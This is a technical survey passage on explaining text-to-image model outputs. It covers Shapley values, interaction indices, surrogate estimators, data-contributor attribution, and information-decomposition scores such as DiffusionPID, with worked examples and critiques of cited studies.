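Scoring "bat" by adding it to an empty prompt gives the word no credit for its interaction with "baseball", while scoring it by removing it from the full prompt gives it all the credit. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a compromise for dividing a payoff that players earn together. He averaged each player's effect on the payoff over every order in which the players could join the group. For prompts, the players are tokens, words or concepts, and the payoff is v.

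### Averaging over all orders

Suppose we build a prompt by adding its tokens one at a time in random order. Each token changes v by some amount when it arrives, and the average of this change over all n! orders is the token's Shapley value. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, write it as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

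The fraction is the share of orders in which the tokens of S, and no others, come before token i.

Two words can be added in only two orders, so each word's Shapley value is the average of its separate and leave-one-out effects, as in the earlier additive fit. "Baseball" gets 0.425 and "bat" 0.525, which sum to 0.95. "Bed" gets 0.51 and "mattress" 0.41, which sum to 0.92.

Both splits add up correctly, but nothing in them shows that the interaction is +0.45 in one pair and −0.78 in the other. The dividends θ_B from the subset expansion explain why:

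$$\phi_i = \sum_{B \ni i} \frac{\theta_B}{|B|}$$

The Shapley value splits each joint effect equally among the tokens that produce it. "Baseball" gets 0.20 + 0.45/2 and "bed" gets 0.90 − 0.78/2. The scores alone do not show how much of each came from the interaction. Two words that did not interact, worth 0.425 and 0.525 in every context, would get the same scores as "baseball" and "bat".

Shapley proved that only one rule meets four conditions, now usually stated as follows:

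- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), the property called completeness earlier.
- Symmetry: two tokens with the same effect in every context get the same score.
- Null player: a token that never changes v gets 0.
- Linearity: if a measurement is the sum of two others, such as the number of hats plus the number of lighthouses, each token's score is the sum of its two separate scores.

To prove this, first suppose that v has a single nonzero dividend, θ_B. Tokens outside B never change v, so they get 0. The tokens in B are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which must sum to θ_B. Every value function is a constant plus a sum of such functions, so the general result follows by linearity.

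Equal shares can seem odd as a description of a prompt, even to someone who accepts all four conditions for dividing money. In "baseball bat", "bat" names the object and "baseball" determines which meaning of "bat" applies, but the rule gives each word half of the interaction.

Heidari and Rabusseau also use an older formula for the Shapley value that connects it with integrated gradients. The formula includes each token in the prompt independently with probability t. The expected effect of adding "baseball" is 0.20 + 0.45t, because "bat" is present with probability t, and averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives 0.425 again. Every intermediate value is an average over real prompts, whereas integrated gradients pass through vectors that correspond to no prompt. This removes the ambiguity between xy and x²y, since the Shapley value gives x a score of 1/2 for both.

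### Different prompts with the same scores

Suppose a detector finds a hot-air balloon when, and only when, the prompt contains all three words of "hot air balloon". Each word then has a Shapley value of 1/3. If any one of three synonyms is enough to produce a bed, each synonym also gets 1/3. Three words that each contribute 1/3 independently of the others get the same values.

Leave-one-out effects would distinguish these cases, with values of 1, 0 and 1/3 per word. But they would also make the synonyms appear to do nothing, as happened when Lin and colleagues replaced one word at a time in the prompt about a chief executive. The Shapley value avoids that mistake because it also counts orders in which a synonym comes first.

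Competition between words can show up in the scores. For the invented castle and coaster, "coaster" gets (0.90 + 0.10)/2 = 0.50 and the castle's name gets (0 − 0.80)/2 = −0.40. The user can see from the negative score which word to remove.

The scores also depend on what counts as a player. If a style appears only when "Van", "Gogh" and "cow" are all present, each token gets 1/3, so the artist's name gets 2/3 in total. Treating "Van Gogh" as one player lowers its share to 1/2. Paying artists by Shapley value may therefore give more to those with longer names unless the tokens of each name are grouped first.

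### Three ways to score a pair

An interaction index adds scores for pairs of tokens, and sometimes for larger sets. In a prompt of two words, the pair's score is simply their interaction. In a longer prompt, the interaction of tokens i and j can depend on the set T of other tokens present:

$$I_{ij}(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T)$$

For "hot" and "air" it is 0 without "balloon" and 1 with it. The three best-known indices summarize these values differently.

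Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced the Shapley interaction index in 1999. It averages the interaction over contexts, giving equal total weight to each possible number of other tokens present. For "hot" and "air", the index is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. For a single token, the same definition gives the ordinary Shapley value.

The Shapley-Taylor index (2020) uses random orders of the tokens. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) defines T as the tokens that come before both members of the pair. "Balloon" comes before both "hot" and "air" in one third of the orders, so the pair gets 1/3. In the second-order version, which stops at pairs, each word gets only its effect on its own, v({i}) − v(∅), which is 0 here. As in a Taylor series, the lower-order terms are exact and the last term includes everything left over.

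Faith-Shap, which Che-Ping Tsai and two colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the scores that best predict v. The second-order version predicts the value of a prompt by adding the scores of all words and pairs of words in it. The scores minimize a weighted sum of squared prediction errors, and the predictions must be exact for the empty and full prompts.

For "hot air balloon", let each word have the score a and each pair the score b. The full prompt requires 3a + 3b = 1. The predicted value is then a for a one-word prompt and 2a + b = a + 1/3 for a two-word prompt, but the true value is 0 for both. Prompts of these two sizes have equal weight, so the best choice is a = −1/6, which gives b = 1/2 and errors of −1/6 and +1/6.

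| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor, second order | Faith-Shap, second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three words needed: each word | 1/3 | 0 | −1/6 |
| All three words needed: each pair | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| All three words needed: sum of scores | 5/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one word enough: each word | 1/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Any one word enough: each pair | −1/2 | −2/3 | −1/2 |
| Any one word enough: sum of scores | −1/2 | 1 | 1 |

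All three indices distinguish the two cases, which the Shapley values alone could not. The Shapley interaction index scores each pair by its average interaction, and this score does not change if one also computes scores for triples. However, the scores for words and pairs do not sum to the total effect. A correction called k-SII restores the total by subtracting half of each pair's score from the score of each of its two words. In these examples, k-SII gives the same numbers as Faith-Shap.

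Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores both add up to the total effect. Shapley-Taylor also preserves the exact effect of each word on its own, whereas Faith-Shap gives the best predictions under its weights but makes the single-word scores harder to interpret. For example, the −1/6 for "hot" offsets part of the pair scores, which would otherwise make the predictions too high. It does not mean that the word prevents balloons. At third order, both indices assign the whole effect of 1 to the triple and 0 to everything else.

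*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for all three indices in terms of dividends. The formulas show that the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap, which agree on pairs in shorter prompts, differ in longer ones. If an effect needs four words, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/3 of it, Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and Shapley-Taylor gives 1/6.

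The weights matter to someone editing a finished prompt. For a ten-word prompt, the Shapley interaction index gives a weight of 1/9 to the interaction of two words when the other eight are present. Shapley-Taylor gives it only 1/45, the probability that those two words come last in a random order. Faith-Shap weights its fitting error 70 times as heavily for each one-word or nine-word subset of the prompt as for each five-word subset.

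Weighting every prompt equally gives another family of scores, named after John Banzhaf. The Banzhaf value of a token is its average effect over all subsets of the other tokens, which equals the token's amount in the equally weighted additive fit. It matches the Shapley value for two words, but for "hot air balloon" it is 1/4 per word, so the scores sum to only 3/4.

### Scoring a group as a whole

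Tsang and colleagues object to using an interaction score as a pair's contribution. For example, the Shapley-Taylor index gives a positive score to "bad" and "awful", the pair discussed earlier. They argue that the size of an interaction should be used to decide whether features belong together, and a separate number should measure what those features contribute. Similarly, all three indices give "bed" and "mattress" a score of −0.78, although the two words together nearly always produce a bed.

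Their method, Archipelago, scores a set of features I by its joint effect when everything else is at the baseline:

$$\phi(I) = v(I) - v(\varnothing)$$

"Bed" and "mattress" get 0.92 as a pair, "baseball" and "bat" get 0.95, and "hot air balloon" gets 1.

To find the sets, Archipelago measures each pair's interaction once with all the other features present and once with none of them, then averages the squares of the two results. Pairs that interact and share a member merge into one set. Each pair of words in "hot air balloon" interacts when the third is present, so all three words end up in one set. If no interactions remain between the sets, their scores sum to the total effect.

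The criticism is fair if someone reads only the pair's score. But the Shapley-Taylor scores are 0.90 for "bed", 0.80 for "mattress" and −0.78 for the pair, and together they correctly show that either word is enough on its own. Archipelago's single score of 0.92 does not show whether both words are needed. For the castle and coaster, its score would be 0.10, which does not show that "coaster" alone scores 0.90.

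Archipelago also assumes that no interaction among more than three features depends on a particular mix of present and absent ones. Generated images also add noise. With 100 images per prompt, an estimated interaction can have a standard error of 0.10, so its square averages up to 0.01 even for words that do not interact. The method needs a threshold, and if the threshold is too low, nine false links are enough to merge a ten-word prompt into one set.

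### The number of images

Exact scores for a prompt of n words require images from many seeds for all 2ⁿ subsets of those words. Ten words and 100 seeds require 102,400 images, which would take about 28 hours at one second per image. Twenty words would take more than three years. For ten words, Archipelago's pairwise test needs only 112 of the 1,024 subsets, or 11,200 images.

Hasegawa and Okada show that the difficulty of computing the Shapley-Taylor index exactly depends on the form of v. They prove that the problem is #P-hard when v is stored as a general network of tensors, so a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist. Fast parallel computation is possible when v is a simple chain of small tensors. An image generator does not provide v in either form, so researchers have to estimate it from images.

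Random sampling is the simplest approach. Each sample uses a random order of the ten words and a new seed. Adding the words one at a time produces 11 images, from the empty prompt to the full one, and the change at each step is recorded for the word just added. The Shapley value already averages over orders, so the same average can cover seeds, and generating 100 images for each prompt is unnecessary. A thousand orders take 11,000 images. With a yes-or-no detector, each recorded change is −1, 0 or 1, so the standard error of a word's score is at most about 0.03. The estimates sum exactly to the average difference between the full-prompt and empty-prompt images.

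Estimating interactions takes more samples than estimating scores for single tokens. Thies and colleagues analyze an estimator that reuses every sampled subset for every score. For the Shapley interaction index on a prompt of n tokens, the bound on the estimator's variance grows with log n for single tokens, n for pairs and n² for triples. Going from ten tokens to twenty can therefore double the variance for pairs and quadruple it for triples, with the same number of samples.

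### Fitting a surrogate

A surrogate is a simple model trained to predict v from which tokens are present. Once it fits well, one can compute the scores from it without generating more images.

ProxySHAP, a method by Thies and colleagues, measures v on sampled subsets of tokens and usually fits an ensemble of decision trees to the results. A branch of one tree might predict 0.30 if "bat" is present and "baseball" is absent. The method calculates each branch's exact contribution to an index and adds up the contributions, so two tokens can get a nonzero pair score at this stage only if some branch tests both. An optional last step estimates the interactions in the ensemble's errors and adds them to the scores.

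They tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets of tables, text, images and molecules, plus synthetic functions and the image-text model CLIP. They measured error as the squared error of the scores divided by the sum of the squared true scores, averaged over 30 cases per dataset. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. An earlier regression method could still be more accurate for pairs, given about 30 features and many samples.

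The correction step helped mostly with fewer than 30 features. With enough samples it improved pair scores for up to 90 features, but it made triple scores worse above 30. In the CLIP test, which had 60 to 72 players per image and caption, it made the computation about ten times slower without improving the result. The correction should help with a prompt of ten or fifteen words.

In those tests, unlike in image generation, measuring the same subset twice gives the same value. With generated images, a surrogate can fit the random variation between seeds, and the correction step then adds some of that noise back. Thies and colleagues note that tree surrogates may have an advantage when the model under study is also made of trees, although ProxySHAP performed well on other models too.

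A surrogate needs fewer samples if it is built around known structure. Heidari and Rabusseau give theirs the same connections as the molecule it describes, so distant atoms can interact only through the atoms between them. They report a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact Shapley values from as few as 50 model evaluations. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores, so it measures only whether their proportions are right. A prompt has no comparable map of which words can interact, and the text encoder lets distant words influence each other directly.

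None of these tests measured interactions between the words of an image prompt. Lin and colleagues came closest by replacing up to two words at once, but their formula combines the results into one score per word. Jeong and Lee compared two concepts within the same image, without subtracting what each produces alone. Evidence about pairs of prompt words therefore comes mostly from individual examples and tests of particular failures, and does not show how large a typical interaction is.

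### Crediting the artists in the training data

Lu and colleagues use Shapley values and a surrogate to credit contributors of training data, whom they identify by labels in the captions, such as artists' names. Their v(S) measures the images from a model trained only on data from the contributors in S. An artist's score therefore reflects the effect of the artist's pictures on the model, not the effect of the artist's name in a user's prompt.

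Training a model for every subset S is impossible with hundreds of artists. SurrogateSHAP instead uses the fully trained model to generate images only for the labels in S, in proportion to their frequency in the training data. It measures this collection, repeats the process for several hundred subsets, fits decision trees to the results and calculates the Shapley values from the trees. This assumes that a model trained only on S would generate images for those artists' labels much as the full model does.

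Each prompt names one artist, as in "a Post-Impressionist painting by" followed by the name, so two names cannot interact in the text encoder the way words in the same prompt can. When v is the average aesthetic score, the shortcut makes the value of a group a weighted average of its members' separate scores. Adding an artist changes this average by an amount that depends on who is already in the group, so artists interact in v even though the model generates images for each one independently.

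Lu and colleagues first tested the surrogate on synthetic functions with ten players and interactions among up to three of them. With 512 of the 1,024 possible subsets, the error of its Shapley values was 0.010, compared with 0.085 for KernelSHAP, a standard regression method. Because the test used half of all subsets, it gives little evidence about accuracy with very small samples. KernelSHAP did well when the function was additive.

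On real data, the shortcut's error relative to retraining, as a fraction of the range of v, was 0.07 for 20 classes of small photographs, 0.12 for 258 artists and 0.27 for 100 fashion brands. Retraining with another random seed gave differences of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12 respectively, so the shortcut was least reliable for the brands. The shortcut reduced the time per subset from 129 to 11 minutes for the artists and from 105 to 35 minutes for the brands.

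They then retrained models on random halves of the contributors and checked whether the sum of the contributors' scores ranked these models correctly. The table shows rank correlations in percent, where 100 is a perfect ranking:

| Contributors and measure | SurrogateSHAP | Shapley values from shortened fine-tuning | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classes, Inception score | 79.7 | 40.0 | 48.3 |
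| Photo classes, FID | 51.2 | −14.1 | 34.8 |
| Artists, aesthetic score | 39.0 | 18.9 | −0.2 |
| Brands, diversity | 32.4 | 20.3 | −3.9 |
| Brands, perceptual distance | 42.6 | 18.6 | −1.5 |

For the artists, the text of the paper gives 44.1 instead of 39.0. Both figures are well above those of the alternatives but too low to support precise payments. Interactions may explain part of the shortfall, because even exact Shapley values predict poorly when contributions do not add up. Leave-one-out probably fails for the artists because removing one of the 258 changes the model less than retraining with another seed does.

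Retraining without some of the artists gave further support. The aesthetic score fell by 7.7% without the 20% of artists who scored highest, and rose by 3.6% without the 20% who scored lowest.

The last test looked for the source of a bias in a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on skin images from ten hospitals. In the model's images, signs of male or female sex correlated with signs of melanoma, at 0.21. SurrogateSHAP attributed most of this bias to one hospital, and retraining without that hospital's images reduced the correlation to almost zero. Removing the hospital whose own labels had the strongest correlation reduced it only to 0.11. Lu and colleagues conclude that interactions between hospitals caused part of the bias. The retraining result shows that SurrogateSHAP identified the right hospital, but a single score per hospital cannot show whether that hospital's effect came from an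 interaction.

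## Measuring contributions as information

Computing Shapley values and interaction indices usually requires generating new images for many versions of a prompt. Using the log-likelihood of an existing image, v(S) = log p(x | S), avoids this because the image x stays fixed and only the words S given to the network change. This measures each word's contribution in bits. A word that makes an image eight times as likely carries 3 bits of information about it, because 2³ = 8.

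### From denoising errors to bits

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, calculate this information from the noise predictions of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Like Yu and Gao's lift score, their method measures how much a phrase c reduces the squared error in predicting known noise. Adding up the reduction over all noise levels gives the log-likelihood ratio:

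$$\log \frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)} = \frac12\int \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z,c)\|^2\Big]\,d\alpha$$

Here α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. The equation is exact for the best possible denoiser and builds on a theorem that Dongning Guo and two colleagues proved in 2005. The average of the ratio over all images and captions is the mutual information between them.

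The ratio can be negative for a single image, because a phrase can make that image less likely. It is also a small difference between two large errors, so estimates of it are noisy. Kong and colleagues therefore use a second estimator as well, based only on the difference between the two predictions, d = ε_θ(z, c) − ε_θ(z, ∅). Expanding the squares gives

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z,c)\|^2=\|d\|^2+2\,\big(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z,c)\big)\cdot d$$

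For the best possible denoiser, the last term averages to zero over the images that belong to c. If the remaining error still correlated with d, the network could use that correlation to improve its prediction, so the prediction would not have been the best possible. The second estimator leaves out this term:

$$i^{o}(x;c)=\frac12\int \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\|d\|^2\big]\,d\alpha$$

This estimate is never negative because it uses squares. It is also less noisy, but it equals the log-likelihood ratio only on average. In the earlier example with predictions of 0.20 and 0.30, the first estimator's term was +0.006 or −0.006, depending on the true noise. The second estimator's term is 0.01 in both cases, so it cannot show whether the phrase helped.

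The two can be infinitely far apart. Suppose only two images exist, one of a cat and one of a dog, each equally likely and each fully determined by its word. For the cat image and the word "dog", the log-likelihood ratio is minus infinity, but the second estimator gives plus infinity because the two predictions still differ as the noise disappears. The second estimator is therefore safest for phrases that fit the image.

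*MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested such estimators on 40 synthetic problems with known answers. The two versions that used the squared difference succeeded on 37 and 39 of them, compared with 35 for an earlier diffusion-based method. When the true information was high, the squared difference consistently underestimated it, because trained networks smooth out differences that perfect denoisers would show. These tests support the formula for averages over a dataset. They used networks trained for each problem, so they do not show how accurate the score of a single image is in Stable Diffusion.

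Kong and colleagues also switched off classifier-free guidance for their measurements, so the scores describe the model's unguided predictions. Most people, however, generate images with guidance.

### A map for each word, and the role of context

A squared error is a sum over the cells of the latent, so either estimator also splits into one value per cell. These values form a heat map when enlarged to the size of the image. Because the network predicts each cell's noise from the whole noisy latent, the value at one position is not exactly the information that the word carries about that position alone.

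To measure what a word adds to the rest of its caption, Kong and colleagues give that rest to the network in both predictions and include the word in only one of them. If y is the word and c now stands for the other words, this conditional information is

$$i(x;y\mid c)=\log p(x\mid y,c)-\log p(x\mid c)$$

If the value function is the log-likelihood, the information a word provides given its context is its leave-one-out effect. The information it provides without context, log p(x | y) − log p(x), is its separate effect. The difference between the two is the interaction between the word and its context.

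One of their example photographs shows a plane, and its caption contains both "airplane" and "turboprop". The map for "airplane" alone highlights the plane, but the conditional map does not. With invented numbers, "airplane" might carry 10 bits about the photograph, the rest of the caption 12 bits, and the full caption 12.1 bits. The conditional information of "airplane" is then only 0.1 bits, because "turboprop" already indicates the kind of object. The interaction is 12.1 − 10 − 12 = −9.9 bits, so this is another pair like "bed" and "mattress".

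Context affects the scores of nouns much less than those of more abstract words. For the nouns in 100 captioned photographs, the scores with and without context had a correlation of 0.89. For a smaller set of verbs, adjectives, prepositions and other abstract words, the correlation was 0.17, and most of the conditional scores were close to zero. Kong and colleagues conclude that such words are highly redundant with their context. However, deleting a word leaves a gap in the caption, so these scores have the same problem with broken grammar as word removal.

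They also tested whether the information score can pick an image's true caption over versions with the words in the wrong order. For captions that describe a relation, such as a boy sitting on a chair, it was right 69.1% of the time. OpenCLIP, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 2.1 shares, was right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. The information score's accuracy depended heavily on the relation. It was 84.1% for "wearing" but 51.2% for "to the left of" and 49.3% for "to the right of". Those last two relations make up about 65% of the examples, so the 69.1% must be an average over relations, not examples. Scores for words such as "left" are therefore not very reliable in this model.

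### Splitting the information between two phrases

Conditional information shows that "airplane" adds little, but a single difference cannot separate two opposite effects. Two phrases may partly repeat each other and also produce something together that neither could produce alone. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, tries to measure both. It divides the information that two phrases carry about a target into four parts:

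$$i_{12}=r+u_1+u_2+s,\qquad i_1=r+u_1,\qquad i_2=r+u_2$$

Here i₁ and i₂ are the amounts for each phrase alone, and i₁₂ is the amount for both. The redundancy r is what both phrases tell about the image, u₁ and u₂ are the unique parts, and s is the synergy, which only the combination provides. Subtracting the last two equations from the first gives

$$i_{12}-i_1-i_2=s-r$$

The left side is the interaction on the log-likelihood scale. An interaction of zero could therefore mean no synergy and no redundancy, or 5 bits of each. The three measured amounts are not enough to determine the four unknown parts, so researchers have to define one of them, usually redundancy.

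Dewan, Zawar and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, apply the decomposition to Stable Diffusion 2.1. The method works as follows:

1. Generate an image from the full prompt and add noise to it at 50 sampled levels.
2. At each level, predict the noise with an empty prompt, with each phrase alone and with both phrases.
3. Turn the differences into i₁, i₂ and i₁₂, for each cell of the latent or for the whole image.
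4. Obtain the probability p of each phrase from BERT, by giving it a text that consists only of a gap and reading off how likely the phrase is to fill it.
5. Calculate the redundancy from these numbers, then the unique parts and the synergy.

One pair takes about 200 network calls if each level uses one noise sample. All 45 pairs in a ten-word prompt would take about 2,800 calls, roughly as many as generating 47 images with guidance at 30 steps each. This is far less computation than generating the 102,400 images needed for a full set of dividends, but it covers only pairs.

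The simplest measure of redundancy would be the smaller of i₁ and i₂. But two phrases can carry the same amount of information about different things. Dewan and colleagues follow a 2018 proposal by Conor Finn and Joseph Lizier, which splits each phrase's information into two parts before comparing them. The first is the phrase's surprisal h = −log p, which is large for rare phrases. The second is the surprisal that remains once the image is known, h − i. The redundancy takes the smaller value of each part:

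$$r=\min(h_1,\,h_2)-\min(h_1-i_1,\;h_2-i_2)$$

The conditional version differs only in giving the rest of the prompt to the image network in all four predictions and to BERT as the text around the gap.

### How much depends on BERT

Suppose that "bed" carries 5 bits about an image, "mattress" 6 bits and the two together 6.5 bits. The table shows the decomposition for two invented sets of BERT probabilities:

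| Surprisal of "bed" / "mattress" | Redundancy | Unique to "bed" | Unique to "mattress" | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits / 13 bits | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 13 bits / 10 bits | 6 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The image and the image model are the same in both rows. Changing only the language model's estimate of which word is more common triples the synergy and eliminates the unique part of "mattress".

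Some algebra shows why. If phrase 1 is the more probable one, the formula simplifies to

$$r=\max\big(i_1,\; i_2-(h_2-h_1)\big)$$

The redundancy is then never smaller than i₁, so the unique part of the more probable phrase is never positive. The formula can also give a positive redundancy when the words share no meaning. Suppose "bed" carries 5 bits, the rarer word "gyroscope" carries none, and the two together carry 5. The formula gives a redundancy of 5, a unique part of −5 for "gyroscope" and a synergy of 5. Finn and Lizier allow negative unique parts and interpret them as misinformation, but someone looking at a redundancy map would probably conclude that the model confuses the two objects.

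This problem is worse for single pixels. Kong and colleagues' color scale for pixel maps ends at 0.15 bits, but h₂ − h₁ is a whole bit when BERT's probabilities differ by only a factor of two. With the formula as printed, the second term in the maximum would then nearly always be negative, so the redundancy map would be the ordinary information map of the more probable phrase.

The two models' numbers may be incompatible. If BERT gives "bed" a surprisal of 10 bits but the image network's estimate is that the word carries 12 bits, the remaining surprisal is −2 bits, which corresponds to an impossible probability of 4. This could not happen in a single consistent probability model, but the probabilities from BERT and Stable Diffusion need not be consistent with each other.

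DiffusionPID also treats the squared-difference estimator as equal to the log-likelihood ratio for every image, but Kong and colleagues proved only that the two are equal on average. Their proof covers images paired with the phrase being scored, whereas DiffusionPID scores single phrases on images made from longer prompts. Neither group's estimates are guaranteed to be upper or lower bounds, because each estimate combines two imperfect predictions whose errors enter with opposite signs.

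### Homonyms, synonyms and similar objects

Dewan and colleagues had language models write most of their prompts and generated the images with a fixed seed. For words with two meanings, they used 242 prompts, placing each of 121 words in two contexts. In the examples they show, "bat" has high synergy with "baseball" but not with "he" or "swung". "Bowl" has high synergy with "ceramic" in one prompt and with "game" in another. One would expect this if the context word selects the meaning of the ambiguous word.

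In one failed example, the prompt used "mole" to mean a spy among coworkers, but the model drew the animal. Dewan and colleagues attribute the failure to the low synergy between "mole" and "coworker". But the method scored the picture that the model had already produced. The word "coworker" provides little information about a picture of an animal, so the low score may only reflect the fact that the model drew the wrong thing.

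Dewan and colleagues used 132 prompts to test synonyms. The redundancy map for "bed" and "mattress" covers the bed, and the one for "cube" and "cuboid" covers the object that both words name. They compared these maps with the overlap of two single-word maps, taken from attention or from Kong and colleagues' method, and found the overlaps much sparser. Their procedure makes sparse overlaps likely, because they kept only pixels more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean before intersecting the single-word maps. If the values are normally distributed, that is about 7% of each map, so the overlap can cover at most about 7% of the image.

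They also paired similar but different objects, taking 798 pairs from the dictionary database WordNet and 197 from the categories of a photo collection. For example, the model fused "elephant" and "cat" into one animal, and drew only one object for "chair" and "sofa". Redundancy is high on the fused or single object, and they conclude that the model confuses the two meanings. As with overlapping attention maps, the high redundancy may be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

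All the results on homonyms, synonyms and similar objects are selected pictures, some with a score printed beside them. Dewan and colleagues do not report for how many of the 242 homonym prompts synergy was high when the model chose the right meaning, or whether redundancy was higher among the 798 pairs when an object was missing. Either result would have been much stronger evidence than the examples. Their pictures of unique parts, such as a map for "toothbrush" that highlights the bristles, and their trials of removing redundant words are also selected examples.

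### Occupations, gender and ethnicity

To quantify bias, Dewan and colleagues combined 188 occupations with "male" and "female", generated an image for each of the 376 prompts and measured the redundancy between the gender and the occupation. They rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1. A high value for "male" and "doctor" would mean that "doctor" already gives the model much of the information that "male" does.

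| Occupation | Redundancy with "male" | Redundancy with "female" |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.871 | 0.090 |
| Plumber | 0.605 | 0.038 |
| Judge | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Babysitter | 0.240 | 0.531 |
| Teacher | 0.098 | 0.419 |
| Average of all 188 | 0.286 | 0.194 |

The individual occupations mostly follow familiar stereotypes, which suggests that the score measures something real. But the experiment does not support Dewan and colleagues' conclusion that the lower average for "female" shows a significant bias against generating women in any occupation. Every prompt named a gender, so the experiment did not measure how often the model draws a woman when the prompt says only "doctor". Lin and colleagues measured such rates directly by replacing words, though with few images. The rescaling also makes every value depend on the most extreme ones in the dataset, and one image per prompt is too few to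 estimate how much another seed would change the scores.

BERT may also contribute to the difference, because the redundancy calculation directly uses the probabilities BERT assigns to "male", "female" and each occupation. An auditor who finds a gap between the two columns would need further tests to tell how much of it comes from the image model. One easy check would be to repeat the calculation with equal probabilities for "male" and "female".

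Across the same 188 occupations, redundancy with the ethnic label averaged 0.133 for Black, 0.233 for Asian, 0.255 for Caucasian and 0.236 for Hispanic. Dewan and colleagues cite "engineer" as an occupation that the model associates with Asian people, since its redundancy of 0.156 with "Asian" is the highest of the four. Yet that value is well below the Asian average. Relative to each group's average, "engineer" is most strongly associated with "Black", where its redundancy is 0.126 and the average is 0.133. The conclusion depends on whether one compares raw values or values relative to the average, and the method provides no basis for choosing between them.

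### Competing definitions of redundancy

Even with perfect estimates, the four parts would depend on the definition of redundancy. Kong and colleagues avoided the decomposition partly because it has no standard version, and *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) still describes redundancy as hard to define and compute.

The main alternative in recent work comes from Nils Bertschinger and colleagues, who proposed it in 2014. It starts from the unique part. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two sources and Y the target. Then

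$$U_1=\min_{Q\in\Delta_P} I_Q(X_1;Y\mid X_2)$$

where Δ_P contains every joint distribution that keeps the true relation between X₁ and Y and the true relation between X₂ and Y. The idea is that unique information should depend only on how each source relates to the target by itself. The definition therefore considers every way in which the sources could occur together and takes the smallest amount that X₁ still adds to X₂. The other parts follow by subtraction, and all four are never negative.

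*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives an example in which the target is the result of three coin flips. The first source contains flips 1 and 2, and whether flip 3 matches a fourth flip. The second source contains flip 2 and the fourth flip. Flip 1 is 1 bit of information unique to the first source, flip 2 is 1 bit of redundancy, and flip 3 is 1 bit of synergy, because finding it takes both sources.

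The two definitions can disagree in a simple image model. Suppose a prompt names one of two animals and one of two settings, all four combinations are equally likely, and the image always matches the prompt. Each word alone makes the right image twice as likely, and both words together make it four times as likely. The log-likelihood contributions are 1 bit for each word and 2 bits for both, so they add up.

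| | Definition in DiffusionPID | Bertschinger's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unique to the animal word | 0 | 1 bit |
| Unique to the setting word | 0 | 1 bit |
| Synergy | 1 bit | 0 |

Bertschinger's definition matches the ordinary meaning of the terms here, since "cat" and "beach" give different information about the picture. DiffusionPID's definition assigns the maximum possible redundancy to two words that neither overlap nor interact. Its supporters can reply that each word rules out half of the possible images, and that the definition counts this shared amount as redundant. But the definition would mislead a user who wants to know whether two words repeat each other.

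Finn and Lizier's definition has the advantage of working for one image, or even one pixel. Bertschinger's needs the whole joint distribution, in practice usually over a limited set of outcomes. For this reason, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama used only multiple-choice questions when they applied Bertschinger's definition to 26 models that answer questions about pictures, in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), which studies forecasts that combine text with numerical data, first sorts the text into a fixed number of clusters. For an image generator, one could reduce each picture to a detector's yes-or-no output and vary the words across many prompts. The result would describe the set of prompts but would not explain any single picture.

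Both approaches remain in use. For vision-language models, *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) builds on Finn and Lizier's framework. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) also works with single examples. It uses attention masks to hide all but one part of a text, then measures how much that part raises the log-likelihood of what follows.

Any version is difficult to apply to more than two phrases. In Williams and Beer's framework, three phrases need 18 separate terms and four need 166. DiffusionPID handles only two, so it would have to treat "hot air balloon" as a word and a two-word phrase, or as three pairs of words.

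### Newer image models

The estimators use only the network's predictions, so they do not require cross-attention. They should also work with joint attention, and the velocity that newer models predict can replace the noise. Unlike word removal, the estimators need access to these predictions.

Wang, Franzese and colleagues (2025), in *RFMI*, developed an estimator for models that predict velocities and ran it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It compares the velocity u with and without the prompt y while the model generates the image. With time t running from noise at 0 to the image at 1, the score is

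$$\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{t}{1-t}\;u(z,y)\cdot\big(u(z,y)-u(z,\varnothing)\big)\Big]\,dt$$

They generated several images per prompt, fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring ones and then tested it with other prompts. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.8% for shapes and from 61.2% to 64.0% for numbers of objects. The score therefore seems to be higher for images that follow their prompts.

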